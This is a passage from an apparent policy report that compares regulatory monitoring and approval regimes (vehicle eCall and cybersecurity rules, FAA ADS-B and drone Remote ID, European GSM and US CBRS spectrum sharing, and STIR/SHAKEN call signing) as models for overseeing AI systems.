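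That reply is about what officials want to do with the data, which could change. The platform can still show where a car has been. European lawmakers avoided this problem by barring eCall from collecting a travel history, but they also gave up the chance to spot a dangerous battery before it burns. A monitoring system could record battery temperature without location and keep most of the fire-safety benefit.

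### Cybersecurity and automated driving

UN Regulation 155 requires approval of the carmaker's organisation as well as its cars. The maker must have a management system that identifies and reduces cybersecurity threats across the company and throughout the design of each vehicle. It must also report to the approval authority at least once a year on the attacks it has detected. Each maker runs its own system, so the regulation creates a common duty but not shared infrastructure.

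In the EU, the regulation has applied to new types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024, according to Carscoops. Since the second date, carmakers have had to update their older models or stop selling them. Press reports attributed the withdrawal of nine models to the rule, and S&P Global Mobility confirmed this for five: the Porsche Boxster, 718 Cayman and Macan and the Audi R8 and TT. It estimated that updating even a small, simple model costs more than $1 million, which is hard to recover on a car near the end of its production. CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023) reported that Porsche gave cost as its reason for withdrawing the petrol Macan.

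This rule hurt established companies that still had old designs on sale, although costly rules often favour established companies. Hogg (2024) suggested in *Fortune* that Chinese newcomers might benefit.

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and controlled pollution properly only during them. Authorities had approved the cars based on those tests, although the cars polluted far more on the road.

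Automated driving makes a fixed test even less reliable, because no laboratory can reproduce every situation a car will meet in traffic. The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The carmaker must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities also audit how the company manages safety throughout the vehicle's life.

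Some duties continue after sale. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must continuously monitor and report on performance, so that regulators can assess how the vehicles behave on real roads. Autonomous Vehicle International adds that vehicles must record safety data. Regulators could compare the manufacturers' reports with the claims in the original safety case. But most of the information still comes from the manufacturer, which has a reason to describe its system favourably, so the recorded data will be valuable only if investigators can use them to check the manufacturer's reports.

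The forum has numbered the new rules UN Regulation 185. They cover cars, vans, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Autonomous Vehicle International expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption. That seems too early, because countries in the 1958 agreement normally have six months to object to a new regulation, so it will probably enter into force at the beginning of 2027. Each country decides whether to apply it. The forum also prepared parallel technical rules that don't depend on type approval, for countries where carmakers certify their own vehicles, including the United States.

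## What did the requirement that aircraft broadcast their position cost and achieve?

European regulators made eCall a condition of approving new car designs, so it spread only as fast as people replaced their cars. The FAA wanted nearly every aircraft in busy US airspace, including those built decades earlier, to broadcast its position from the same date. It therefore made broadcasting a condition of flying in that airspace and gave owners almost ten years to buy the equipment.

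### Broadcasting and receiving

An aircraft with ADS-B Out calculates its position from satellite signals, usually GPS, and broadcasts it with its altitude, velocity and identity. According to the FAA's 2025 filing *Supporting Statement, Part A*, about 800 ground stations receive these broadcasts for air traffic controllers. ADS-B updates an aircraft's position about once a second, compared with every 5 to 12 seconds for radar. It also stays accurate at long range and works where a radar tower would be impractical. But unlike radar, which measures an aircraft's position, ADS-B relies on the aircraft to report it correctly.

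ADS-B In is the receiving equipment. It shows pilots nearby aircraft on a cockpit display or tablet, and some versions sound an alert. US rules require ADS-B Out but not ADS-B In.

A transmitter mostly helps controllers and other pilots, so aircraft owners have little reason to buy one. A receiver helps its owner immediately if other aircraft are transmitting. If every aircraft transmits and half of them can also receive, at least one of the two crews can see the other in three quarters of chance encounters. Requiring transmitters therefore makes receivers worth buying voluntarily, and many private pilots have bought portable ones.

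### Two radio links

The United States allows two radio links for ADS-B. Aircraft at 18,000 feet and above must use 1090 MHz, the international standard. Those that stay lower may use 978 MHz, which has room for free weather reports that 1090 MHz can't carry. A receiver for one frequency can't pick up aircraft on the other, so ground stations rebroadcast each aircraft's message on the second frequency.

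Rebroadcasting works only within range of a ground station. Beyond that, two aircraft on different links may not appear on each other's displays, although both owners have paid for ADS-B. Pilots' groups called this a safety hazard when they commented on the proposed rule. The FAA replied that the display would warn pilots when they left the coverage area, and that they would then keep clear of other aircraft by looking out of the window, as before. It also accepted that the delay from rebroadcasting might limit future uses. A receiver that covers both frequencies avoids the problem.

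The FAA kept both links partly because owners had already bought equipment for each and partly because it didn't want to make one group of owners pay for another's needs. As a result, part of a system that could have worked directly between aircraft came to depend on ground stations.

### From the proposal to the deadline

The FAA proposed the rule in October 2007 and published it on 28 May 2010, with a compliance date of 1 January 2020. *Automatic Dependent Surveillance—Broadcast (ADS–B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010) covers all airspace from 18,000 feet up, the airspace around busy and medium-sized airports, and the airspace within 30 nautical miles of the busiest ones. It also covers most airspace above 10,000 feet over the 48 contiguous states, and part of the Gulf of Mexico. After pilots who fly over mountains complained, the FAA exempted most flights within 2,500 feet of the ground.

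The penalty for not having ADS-B is losing access to this airspace, but nothing physically stops an aircraft from entering without it. Controllers can still see the aircraft on radar and guide it safely. The FAA's *ADS-B Progress Report* (2019) says that the agency monitors the airspace and acts against violators after the flight. Owners can request an exception in advance, but the FAA doesn't intend exceptions for routine use.

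The 2007 proposal would have required antennas on both the top and the bottom of each aircraft, so that other aircraft could receive its signal more reliably. Owners of small aircraft objected to the cost. The FAA agreed that controllers needed only the bottom antenna and dropped the requirement for a top one. It also relaxed the required accuracy from 30 metres to about 93 metres (0.05 nautical miles), which is too imprecise for some planned cockpit displays of runway traffic. These changes made the mandate cheaper but gave up some of the benefit pilots could have gained from one another's broadcasts.

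Commenters disagreed about the deadline. The Air Line Pilots Association and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, wanted it sooner, while FedEx and others asked for more time or flexibility. The FAA kept the 2020 deadline, reasoning that most airlines could install the equipment during scheduled maintenance and that everyone would have about seven years' experience with the finished ground network. It later gave some operators with older GPS receivers temporary relief from the accuracy requirements but refused to extend the general deadline.

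### Who paid

The official estimates cover 2009 to 2035 and compare the rule with continuing to rely on radar. The table gives them in billions of 2009 dollars. Discounting reduces the value of later costs and benefits, which makes the rule look less worthwhile because owners had to pay before most of the benefits arrived.

| | No discounting | 3 percent a year | 7 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
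| Costs | 3.3 to 7.0 | 2.7 to 5.5 | 2.2 to 4.1 |
| Benefits | 6.8 to 8.5 | 4.0 to 5.0 | 2.1 to 2.7 |
| Net result, low costs and high benefits | +5.2 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Net result, high costs and low benefits | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

At the midpoints of the ranges, the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by about $0.4 billion with a 3 percent discount rate and fall short of them by about $0.7 billion with a 7 percent rate. The FAA nevertheless concluded that the benefits justified the costs, partly because it regarded ADS-B as the foundation for later improvements to air traffic control.

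The rule's quantified benefits were savings in fuel and passengers' time, lower carbon dioxide emissions, and the value of extra flights. They did not include avoided collisions. Although a safety regulator issued the rule, its economic case was mainly about reducing delays.

Private owners gained little relative to their costs because airlines suffer most of the delays. In its proposal, the FAA estimated that equipping general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying except airline flights, would cost between $1.2 billion and $4.5 billion. It later estimated the benefits to those owners at no more than $200 million, so their costs were about 6 to 22 times their benefits. The upper ratio is probably too high for the final rule, because the FAA made the cost estimate before it dropped the requirement for a second antenna.

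Equipment prices also turned out to be manageable for many owners. The FAA says a basic system cost about $2,000 plus installation. At only $2,000 for each of the 137,832 US general aviation aircraft that the agency has since detected with ADS-B, the equipment would have cost about $276 million. That total is far below the original cost estimates but still above the highest estimate of the benefits, and it excludes installation and the much higher cost of equipping business jets.

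The FAA estimated that the requirement would raise costs for both the government and aircraft owners, though some commenters suspected the agency of shifting its own radar costs onto owners. The agency expected to spend about $1 billion less on radar, but it expected the new ground stations and the remaining radars to cost more than that saving.

### How owners responded

Most owners waited until close to the deadline. This resembles the excess inertia that economists found in other networks, but it also had a simpler cause. About 7,500 US aircraft were already transmitting to an older ADS-B standard in 2010, and the FAA decided that their equipment wouldn't satisfy the new rule. Owners who had equipped early would have to pay again, while those who waited could expect cheaper equipment that met the final standard.

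In 2016 the FAA began offering owners of small single-engine aircraft a $500 rebate on broadcasting equipment, after a survey suggested that many would buy it if it cost less than $2,000. The FAA issued more than 10,000 rebates in the first year and reopened the programme in 2018. By November 2019 owners had reserved 20,000 rebates, worth at most $10 million. That was a tiny share of the whole industry's equipment costs, for which the FAA's midpoint estimate was $4.4 billion.

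The next table shows FAA figures for the percentage of each fleet that complied in 2019 and the number of aircraft added in the last two weeks of October.

| Fleet | 1 April 2019 | 1 November 2019 | Added in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major airlines | 72% | 95% | 51 |
| Regional airlines | 65% | 92% | 31 |
| Private and business jets and turboprops | 57% | 73% | 885 |
| Private piston aircraft | 36% | 48% | 2,685 |
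| Government | 55% | 70% | 102 |
| International | 59% | 69% | 377 |

At the beginning of November 2019, 98,154 aircraft complied. By June 2020 the total had risen by about 21,000, to roughly 119,000. By 2025 the FAA had detected ADS-B Out on 144,851 US airline and general aviation aircraft, as well as on foreign and military ones. The 2025 count isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because it includes any aircraft on which the FAA's network has detected the equipment.

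The low figure for piston aircraft was less of a problem than it looks, because many of them rarely enter the covered airspace. The FAA expected about 90 percent of the general aviation aircraft that needed regular access to be ready in time. It forecast that between 2,400 and 6,600 of the 44,000 daily flights in that airspace, or roughly 5 to 15 percent, would still lack ADS-B when the rule took effect.

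### Better surveillance, uncertain savings

The clearest achievement is better surveillance. Controllers at all 24 US centres for high-altitude and long-distance traffic, and at 155 facilities that handle traffic around airports, now receive ADS-B data. They can follow aircraft where radar coverage was poor or absent, including the Gulf of Mexico, the Colorado mountains and low altitudes in Alaska. Search teams get a more accurate last position when an aircraft goes missing.

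Better surveillance also lets controllers space aircraft more closely where they previously had no radar. By 2010, ADS-B had reduced the spacing between some routes from as much as 90 nautical miles to 20. In airspace that already had good radar, the FAA initially planned to apply the existing separation distances more precisely and consider reducing them later.

The financial savings are much less certain. In its proposal, the FAA forecast that handling potential conflicts between flights more efficiently would save 410 million gallons of fuel between 2017 and 2035, but it conceded that the efficiency benefits were "in part, conceptual". Fifteen years later, although the equipment had been compulsory since 2020, the FAA still wrote of "potentially" reducing fuel burn and predicted that the "long-term return on investment will easily be quantified".

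The effect on accidents is also hard to isolate. The FAA reported a noticeable improvement in safety from an early ADS-B programme in Alaska, but that programme also gave pilots terrain information and warnings, and flying in south-east Alaska is unlike flying in most of the country. The FAA left Alaska out of its estimate of the rule's benefits because it expected the gains there even without the rule.

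### False signals, tracking and fees

Anyone with a suitable receiver can read an ADS-B message, and the message contains no proof of who sent it. Someone could broadcast the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist, or jam the real signals. The FAA judged in 2010 that ADS-B was no more vulnerable than existing radar transponders. The FAA's main protection is to combine ADS-B with radar data, so that controllers' software can detect discrepancies between them. A pilot who relies on a portable receiver alone has no such check.

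The FAA rejected encryption because it would limit international use. Digital signatures would show who sent each message while leaving it readable, but they would be hard to fit into the message format. An ADS-B message on 1090 MHz is 120 bits long, and a common type of digital signature takes 512 bits. Changing the format would mean replacing or updating equipment around the world.

Jamming GPS can deprive pilots of navigation and controllers of ADS-B positions at the same time. The FAA accepted that risk because both functions have backups. It planned to keep all 150 of its long-range secondary radars, which work with aircraft transponders, and about half of the secondary radars in the busiest airport areas. Keeping these radars is one reason the agency never expected ADS-B to save it money.

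Because the broadcasts are open, strangers can also follow individual aircraft. Flight-tracking websites publish the broadcasts, and business owners have complained about corporate espionage and extortion. The FAA first answered that "there is no right to privacy" in the national airspace. By 2019 it recognised that privacy worries were discouraging owners from installing the equipment, and it prepared a scheme to give them temporary addresses that the public can't easily link to an aircraft. Pilots on 978 MHz can already use a random address, but only if they haven't filed a flight plan and don't want services from controllers.

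Owners also feared that the government would use the data to charge them for flying. The FAA answered that the rule created no fees and that imposing any would require another rule. But some airports have since billed pilots for landings using the public broadcasts from the transmitters that pilots have to buy.

### The military exception and the Washington collision

The 2010 rule applied to the armed forces on the same terms as to everyone else. Military aircraft that couldn't comply would have to ask controllers for permission, and the FAA promised to negotiate agreements for national defence missions. In July 2019, six months before the deadline, the agency changed the rule so that federal, state and local agencies could switch off ADS-B Out during sensitive missions. The Defense Department received authorisation that September.

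On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying with its ADS-B Out switched off for security reasons. The exception that allowed this was meant for sensitive missions, but the Army used it on a training flight in some of the busiest airspace in the country. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that investigators found the system wouldn't have worked even if the crew had turned it on. If an aircraft routinely flies with its transmitter off, a fault in it can go unnoticed.

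Switching on the helicopter's transmitter might not have been enough, because an airliner without ADS-B In can't receive the signal. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the pilots would have avoided the collision if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In, because they would have had accurate information sooner. The NTSB also found many other causes, including years of warning signs that the FAA missed.

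The FAA had considered requiring receivers long before. Before 2010, the NTSB, the airline pilots' union and others told it that most of the benefits of ADS-B would come from receiving the broadcasts, known as ADS-B In. The agency thought it was too early for a mandate because the technical standards were immature. Congress then ordered it to begin writing a rule on ADS-B In by February 2013. In *Recommendations in Response to Federal Aviation Administration May 30, 2012, Tasking* (2012), the ADS-B In Aviation Rulemaking Committee advised against any mandate because the costs, benefits and government funding were too uncertain. If the FAA did require receivers, the committee wanted military, customs and police aircraft to be exempt.

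The committee represented the aviation industry, whose members would have had to pay for receivers. Even so, its technical objections were reasonable in 2012, when standards for several important uses of ADS-B In didn't exist. But the committee also recommended more development so that the FAA could reconsider, and the FAA still hadn't required receivers when the aircraft collided twelve years later.

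### Where the legislation stands

After the collision, the Senate passed the ROTOR Act and the House of Representatives passed a broader rival bill, the ALERT Act, which tried to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations. On 17 November, Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that negotiators had settled the civilian terms but not the military ones. The negotiators announced a complete agreement on 7 December, under the ROTOR name.

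Congress had not passed the agreement as of 8 December 2026, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). Committee leaders expected to attach it to a year-end package, possibly the government funding bill. Until Congress passes it, ADS-B In remains voluntary and the old exception stays in force. Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, noted that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations were still open.

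The bill would require ADS-B In by 31 December 2031 on civilian and military aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out, except some special and experimental ones. Larger passenger aircraft would need a built-in cockpit system with visual and audible alerts, while some other aircraft could use portable receivers. Some operators could get up to two more years to install the built-in system. The FAA would have a year to propose the detailed rule.

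The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says that routine flights, training to maintain pilots' skills, and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify as sensitive missions. The FAA would have to review the exceptions every year. Auditors would examine the FAA's oversight and compare how often agencies used the exception before and after the change. These checks matter because agencies that benefit from an exception have little reason to report overusing it.

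### Drones and the duty on manufacturers

The FAA's Remote ID rule, published in January 2021, requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, their own position and the position of the control station or take-off point. Nearby phones can pick up the signal over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The FAA generally bars small drones from using ADS-B Out because large numbers of them could crowd the frequencies that other aircraft need.

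The ADS-B rule applies only to aircraft operators, while the Remote ID rule for drones also applies to manufacturers, who must declare to the FAA that each new design meets an accepted technical standard. A drone with built-in Remote ID must test the equipment when it starts, and must not take off if the test fails. Owners of older drones can add a broadcast module or fly without one in designated areas. Drones are cheap and numerous, and many owners have never studied aviation law, so a duty on a few manufacturers is easier to enforce than a duty on owners alone.

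The FAA originally proposed that drones also report over the internet to a network of private service companies. It dropped this requirement after objections about cost, privacy and mobile coverage. The final rule created a common signal but no shared service to collect it, so someone has to be within radio range to identify a drone.

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot who owned a racing-drone shop, challenged the rule as an unconstitutional search. In *Brennan v. Dickson*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the rule in July 2022, reasoning that people who fly drones in the open generally can't expect their location during the flight to be private. The broadcast also doesn't include the owner's name. The FAA keeps names in a separate register that the public can't search by drone identifier, and a similar arrangement could suit identifiers for AI agents. The court ruled only on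 the regulation as written and left open a later challenge if the authorities used the data to follow a particular person over a long period.

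## How do spectrum rules tie permission to transmit to a common standard or database?

If two nearby radio transmitters use the same frequency at once, a receiver may not be able to separate their signals. A user can often get through by transmitting at higher power, but that worsens reception for everyone else. Governments therefore decide who may transmit, on which frequencies and with what equipment, and they can use that authority to bring competitors into a common system. In 1987 the European Community reserved frequencies for phone companies that adopted a common digital standard. In the US 3.5 GHz band, base stations must keep renewing their permission through shared databases.

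### One digital standard for Europe

In the early 1980s, European countries had several incompatible analogue mobile networks, and a phone bought in one country often didn't work in the next. *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) required European Community member states to reserve 905–914 and 950–959 MHz, or equivalent frequencies, for a digital service that would work across the Community. European engineers wrote the common standard, which became known as GSM, and phone companies had to use it to get these frequencies.

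The reservation also helped companies predict what others would do. CEPT (1994), the association of European postal and telecommunications administrations, reasoned that manufacturers and operators needed confidence before they would invest in GSM, and that a commitment to make the same band available across Europe on time would provide it. Similarly, in Katz and Shapiro's model, people pay more for a network that they expect to grow.

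The United States did the reverse. The FCC required a single standard for analogue mobile phones in the early 1980s but let carriers choose their own digital technology in the 1990s. Some chose GSM, some chose CDMA, which the American company Qualcomm developed, and others chose different systems.

Mobile phones became common sooner in western Europe than in the United States. With a common standard, Europeans could use their phones abroad, and manufacturers could sell one model in many countries. An American digital phone often worked only on networks with the same technology, unless it could fall back on the old analogue system. But call charges also differed. Americans usually paid to receive mobile calls, while in Europe the caller paid, and cheap local calls on American landlines made a mobile phone less attractive. Prices aren't clear evidence for Europe's mandate either, because by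 the early 2000s Americans generally paid less per minute and talked for longer.

CDMA's later success is evidence against the GSM mandate. CDMA gained a large market because American carriers were free to choose it, and third-generation standards around the world, including Europe's UMTS, then used its techniques. If the United States had also required GSM, there would have been fewer chances to show that CDMA worked, although South Korea provided another market by making it the national standard.

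The European reservation also outlasted its purpose. In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the European Commission sought to open the GSM frequencies to other technologies. Lawmakers agreed in 2009, after European law had tied those frequencies to one generation of technology for 22 years. The Council of the European Communities directive, as amended, makes the wider 900 MHz band available to GSM, UMTS and other systems.

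### Approving a radio before sale

Regulators reserve bands to control who may transmit, but they also need to know that radios stay within their assigned frequencies. In the United States, the FCC checks this through equipment authorization. The FCC's *Equipment Authorization/ANSI C63* (2013) describes the programme as one of the main ways to prevent harmful interference. Authorization is required for imports as well as sales.

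For devices that need certification, the manufacturer first has a laboratory test the design. The FCC's *Approval Guide* explains that the manufacturer then obtains a registration number and, if it is a first-time applicant, a code that identifies it in all later approvals. The manufacturer sends its application to a private organisation, a Telecommunication Certification Body, which reviews the file and issues the grant. The FCC also used to accept applications, but stopped under its *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2015). Makers of some lower-risk devices can skip the certification body and declare compliance themselves.

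Such an approval covers what a radio can do, but not where its owner will install it or who else will transmit nearby. In the 3.5 GHz band, the FCC dealt with this by making the database part of the approval. Under eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service*, a manufacturer applying for certification must name at least one approved database that the device will use and confirm that the device follows that database's security methods. The device must also be unable to take instructions from unapproved databases.

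### Three tiers of users

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) covers 3550 to 3700 MHz, which the US Navy uses for radar. The radars operate only in some places and at some times, so the FCC adopted rules in 2015 to let others use the band where and when the radars are not operating. Commercial service began in 2020.

Incumbents, mainly military radars but also some satellite ground stations, have first claim on the frequencies. Holders of Priority Access licences come next, with each licence covering a 10 MHz channel in one county. Anyone else who meets basic conditions can use the remaining frequencies without a licence fee, under what the FCC calls General Authorized Access.

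The FCC issues no more than seven priority licences per county, which together cover 70 of the 150 MHz. Where no incumbent is active, general users therefore have at least 80 MHz, plus any priority channels that licence holders aren't using. General users have no right to protection from one another.

### From registration to shutdown

Every base station must register with a database, called a Spectrum Access System, before it first transmits. The station reports its position to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically. The database uses that position to calculate how much interference the station would cause to users with higher priority.

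The station then queries the database for free frequencies and requests a grant for some of them. According to Google Cloud, which runs one of the databases, a grant can cover from 5 to 150 MHz. The grant reserves the frequencies, but the station can't transmit until it sends a short check-in message, called a heartbeat, and receives approval. Each approval soon expires, so the station has to keep checking in.

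Near the coast, private companies operate sensors that detect naval radar. When a sensor picks up a signal, the databases must clear the affected frequencies throughout a predefined area. The Navy doesn't have to announce where its ships are, and the sensor companies may not keep or disclose information about the ships' movements. Before this system, the rules kept commercial stations out of large coastal zones.

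FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2024) describes two methods besides sensors. The military can reserve frequencies at its test and training ranges through an online calendar, and eleven ground radar sites have permanent protection. The table lists the main time limits. The expiry times come from Google Cloud, and the other limits come from the federal rules.

| Event | Time allowed |
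|---|---|
| A phone or other user device must obey its base station | 10 seconds |
| A base station must obey its database | 60 seconds |
| A base station must report a change in its registration details | 60 seconds |
| Permission expires near a protected coast, in the radar frequencies | 4 minutes after the last approval |
| The database must confirm that stations have stopped or moved after radar detection | 300 seconds |
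| Permission expires elsewhere | 6 hours after the last approval |

The four-minute expiry protects the Navy even when communication fails. If a station goes offline, the database can't send it instructions, but the station's permission still runs out within the 300-second limit. Where no radar operates, such a short expiry serves little purpose, and the FCC has allowed database operators to extend permission to as long as 24 hours.

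### When the sensors fail

If a sensor can't tell whether radar is present, the system must assume that it is. This protects the Navy, but a power cut can then shut down commercial networks when people need them most.

In July 2026, Federated Wireless, the largest database operator, warned that Tropical Storm Bertha could knock out sensors along the Gulf coast. It estimated that automatic radar protection would then affect about 60,000 base stations and might disconnect millions of customers. The FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) let the company treat the affected areas as free of radar while its sensors were down. The waiver would expire by 6 August, and the company had to restore protection immediately if the military or civilian authorities asked.

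The order cites 16 similar waivers since September 2022, so the FCC has been using emergency exceptions for a predictable problem. A standing rule for storms would probably work better. Backup power for the sensors would reduce the need for either waivers or a rule.

The National Football League has a waiver that lets coaches' radios keep working through a local internet outage during a game, as long as a database has already authorised them.

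### Databases that compete and cooperate

Several companies run databases, and each base station's owner chooses one. The FCC approves these companies after reviewing their proposals and testing their systems. As part of this process, it consults the Defense Department and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's use of spectrum (FCC, 2015).

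According to *zkSAS* (2026), a paper on verifying the databases' decisions, the competing operators meet their duty to share data by synchronising their records every night. Each may use its own software to allocate frequencies, but the results should substantially match those of a common reference method. The FCC also requires every database to calculate the protected areas of priority licensees consistently. Otherwise, a station's owner could choose the most permissive database.

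The operators share data, so a small database can protect its customers as well as a large one, but the market has still become concentrated. Fierce Network's *Google exits CBRS SAS administration business* reported in June 2026 that Federated Wireless served about 83 percent of devices. Google, one of six authorised operators, stopped accepting customers that month and will close its database on 10 June 2027. *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) quotes Michael Calabrese, who worked with Google on the original proposal, as saying Google surely knew from the start that a database wouldn't be very profitable.

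The coastal sensors may be part of the explanation, because they are expensive to build and a database can't authorise most stations near the coast without sensor data. In 2024 the FCC noted that sensor companies didn't have to serve competing databases, and asked whether they should have to. A database operator without its own sensors may therefore depend on a rival for the data.

Google's departure shouldn't cut anyone off. Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System (SAS) retirement* gives customers a year to move and lets them export their network data. A regulator that relied on a single operator would have found it much harder to replace, which matters when choosing who should run a monitoring system for AI.

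### Growth, interference and the argument over success

NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (2024) counted about 130,000 active base stations in April 2021 and 400,403 in July 2024. Over the same period, the share of US counties with at least one active station rose from 56.4 to 82.7 percent. An earlier NTIA analysis found that in January 2023 four in five stations used only general access and more than 70 percent were in rural areas.

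Growth has since slowed. Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert* gives an industry forum's count of more than 440,000 stations on 1 May 2026. That implies about 1,800 new stations a month since July 2024, down from almost 7,000 a month before. The two counts may use slightly different methods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The evidence on interference is favourable but thin. *CBRS in 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) summarises a panel at which a representative of the cable industry, which uses the band, said there had been no cases of interference with the Navy. The FCC has also called the protection system successful. Neither statement is a measurement, and NTIA's station counts don't measure interference. Government monitoring may provide better evidence. *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification* (Sanders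 and Schumann, 2026) describes a project that has collected more than 20 sensor-years of data on signals in the band.

Mobile carriers object more to wasted spectrum than to interference. Their trade association, CTIA, argues that low power limits and the risk of interruption leave valuable frequencies underused. In the 2020 auction, priority CBRS licences sold for 22 cents per megahertz per person covered, while licences in the neighbouring 3.45 GHz band later sold for 73 to 74 cents. But the economist Paroma Sanyal told the panel that the price doesn't reflect the benefits from small and unusual networks, and in earlier research she attributed the gap more to uncertainty about the rules than to sharing itself.

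Those small networks are the main argument for keeping the system. School districts, factories, farms and rural internet companies can use the band without outbidding a national carrier. A report commissioned by CBRS supporters found that three quarters of the country's 1,580 private 5G networks use it. Critics reply that most stations provide ordinary mobile or home internet service, which doesn't need such an elaborate system. Station counts can't resolve this dispute because they don't show whether a station is busy all day or almost idle. The database operators have detailed coverage data but haven't published it.

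In August 2024, the FCC proposed writing the current radar protections into the regulations and asked whether to allow higher power and relax the check-in requirements. Higher power would let one tower cover more ground, which helps carriers in rural areas, but it could leave room for fewer separate users. Telecompetitor reported that 25 organisations wrote to the FCC's chairman in 2025 to oppose changes to the system.

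The proposals were still pending in 2026. The regulations in force that June did not define the radar protection areas that the databases already use. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Advisor Wants More Study on CBRS Usage* (2026) reported in February that Arpan Sura, an adviser to the chairman, wanted a quantitative way to judge the band's success. Sura also said the FCC had more immediate goals. The final deadline for priority licensees to provide service is in 2030.

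### The earlier television databases

In the early 2010s, before CBRS, the FCC approved databases to manage sharing of television white spaces, the channels that no local TV station uses. A device reported its location and received a list of free channels. The technology worked, but few companies built white-space devices and few customers bought them. Some of the technology is still in use. According to *CBRS By the Numbers* (Muller, 2025), RED Technologies, one of the CBRS operators, also provides a white-space service in North America.

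The white-space databases offered their users less than CBRS does. *TrustSAS* (2019) explains that these systems protected TV stations but weren't designed to prevent interference among the new users. Devices didn't have to report which channels they were using, so the databases had no data on how crowded a channel was. Companies that needed reliable service also couldn't buy an equivalent of a priority licence.

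The frequencies were probably a bigger problem. Large cities, where most customers live, had the fewest empty channels. The government was also preparing to move TV stations onto fewer channels and auction the freed ones to mobile carriers, so nobody knew how much white space would remain. This gave manufacturers little reason to design radios for the market, and radios made in small numbers stayed expensive. CBRS avoided much of this because other countries were using nearby frequencies for 5G, so manufacturers could adapt equipment they already made.

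Requiring a database check can make spectrum sharing safe, but it can't create demand for the product. The FCC saw a similar lack of demand in the 5.9 GHz band, which it had reserved for communication between vehicles.

### From interference to national security

The FCC can also refuse equipment for reasons unrelated to interference. In the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, Congress directed the agency to stop approving equipment on its Covered List, which identifies products and services considered a threat to national security. The list includes telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The federal rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 47* now prohibit authorization of anything on the list, so a Huawei base station would be illegal to sell as a new product even if it passed every radio test.

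The restrictions then extended from products to the companies that test them. FCC (2025) barred laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies owned or controlled by organisations it considers security threats. The bar applies even to products whose makers declare compliance themselves. Butts (2026), in *FCC to Vote on Restrictions for Device Testing, Spectrum for D2D*, reported in October that the agency would vote on banning tests in "non-reciprocal" countries, which could exclude a laboratory because of its location, regardless of who owned it.

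Another proposal would extend the list's effect from equipment sales to phone and data services. According to *Wireless Roundup (June 2026)* (2026), the FCC proposed in May to deny listed companies the automatic permission that most firms have to offer interstate service. It also asked about restricting their connections with other networks.

There are good reasons to use an existing approval system this way. A hostile government could exploit insecure equipment, and a laboratory under its influence could hide the weakness. Congress authorised the original ban, so the FCC didn't invent a new mission for itself. But once every product needed approval, adding a new ground for refusal was much easier than building a separate system to enforce it. It would be just as easy to add new grounds for refusing a frontier AI licence, which a later government could use to pursue trade or foreign policy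 goals.

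## What happened when phone companies had to join common safety systems?

US phone companies must sign many of the calls they put on the network, check the signatures on calls they receive, and refuse calls from any company missing from a federal register. Congress and the FCC imposed these duties to fight illegal robocalls. Robocalls are automated or prerecorded calls, and many are legal, such as a pharmacy's reminder, but fraudsters also use them, often with a false caller ID. Faking the number, known as spoofing, is easy because the caller's own software can supply it.

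The phone industry set up the STIR/SHAKEN framework and a body to govern it in 2018. The TRACED Act of 2019 then made the system compulsory. Large carriers had to use it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, and the FCC gave some smaller companies up to two more years.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a dentist's office calls a patient. The originating carrier, where the call starts, writes a short digital record containing the dentist's number, the patient's number, the time, and an attestation graded A, B or C. It signs the record with a secret key and sends it with the call, along with the address of a certificate that identifies the carrier. Carriers in the middle should pass the record on unchanged.

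The terminating carrier, which serves the patient, downloads the certificate and checks that an approved authority issued it. The certificate contains a public key that matches the secret one. If the public key verifies the signature, the carrier knows which company signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The carrier can use the grade, along with other evidence, to decide whether to put the call through, label it as likely spam or block it.

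The table combines the FCC's description of the three grades with figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells robocall-prevention software, and its figures cover calls arriving at hundreds of phone companies that use the software.

| Grade | What the originating carrier vouches for | Share of all arriving calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
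|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the right to use the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

TransNexus reports that 54.8 percent of calls arrived signed. This is more than the sum of the shares for the three grades, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.

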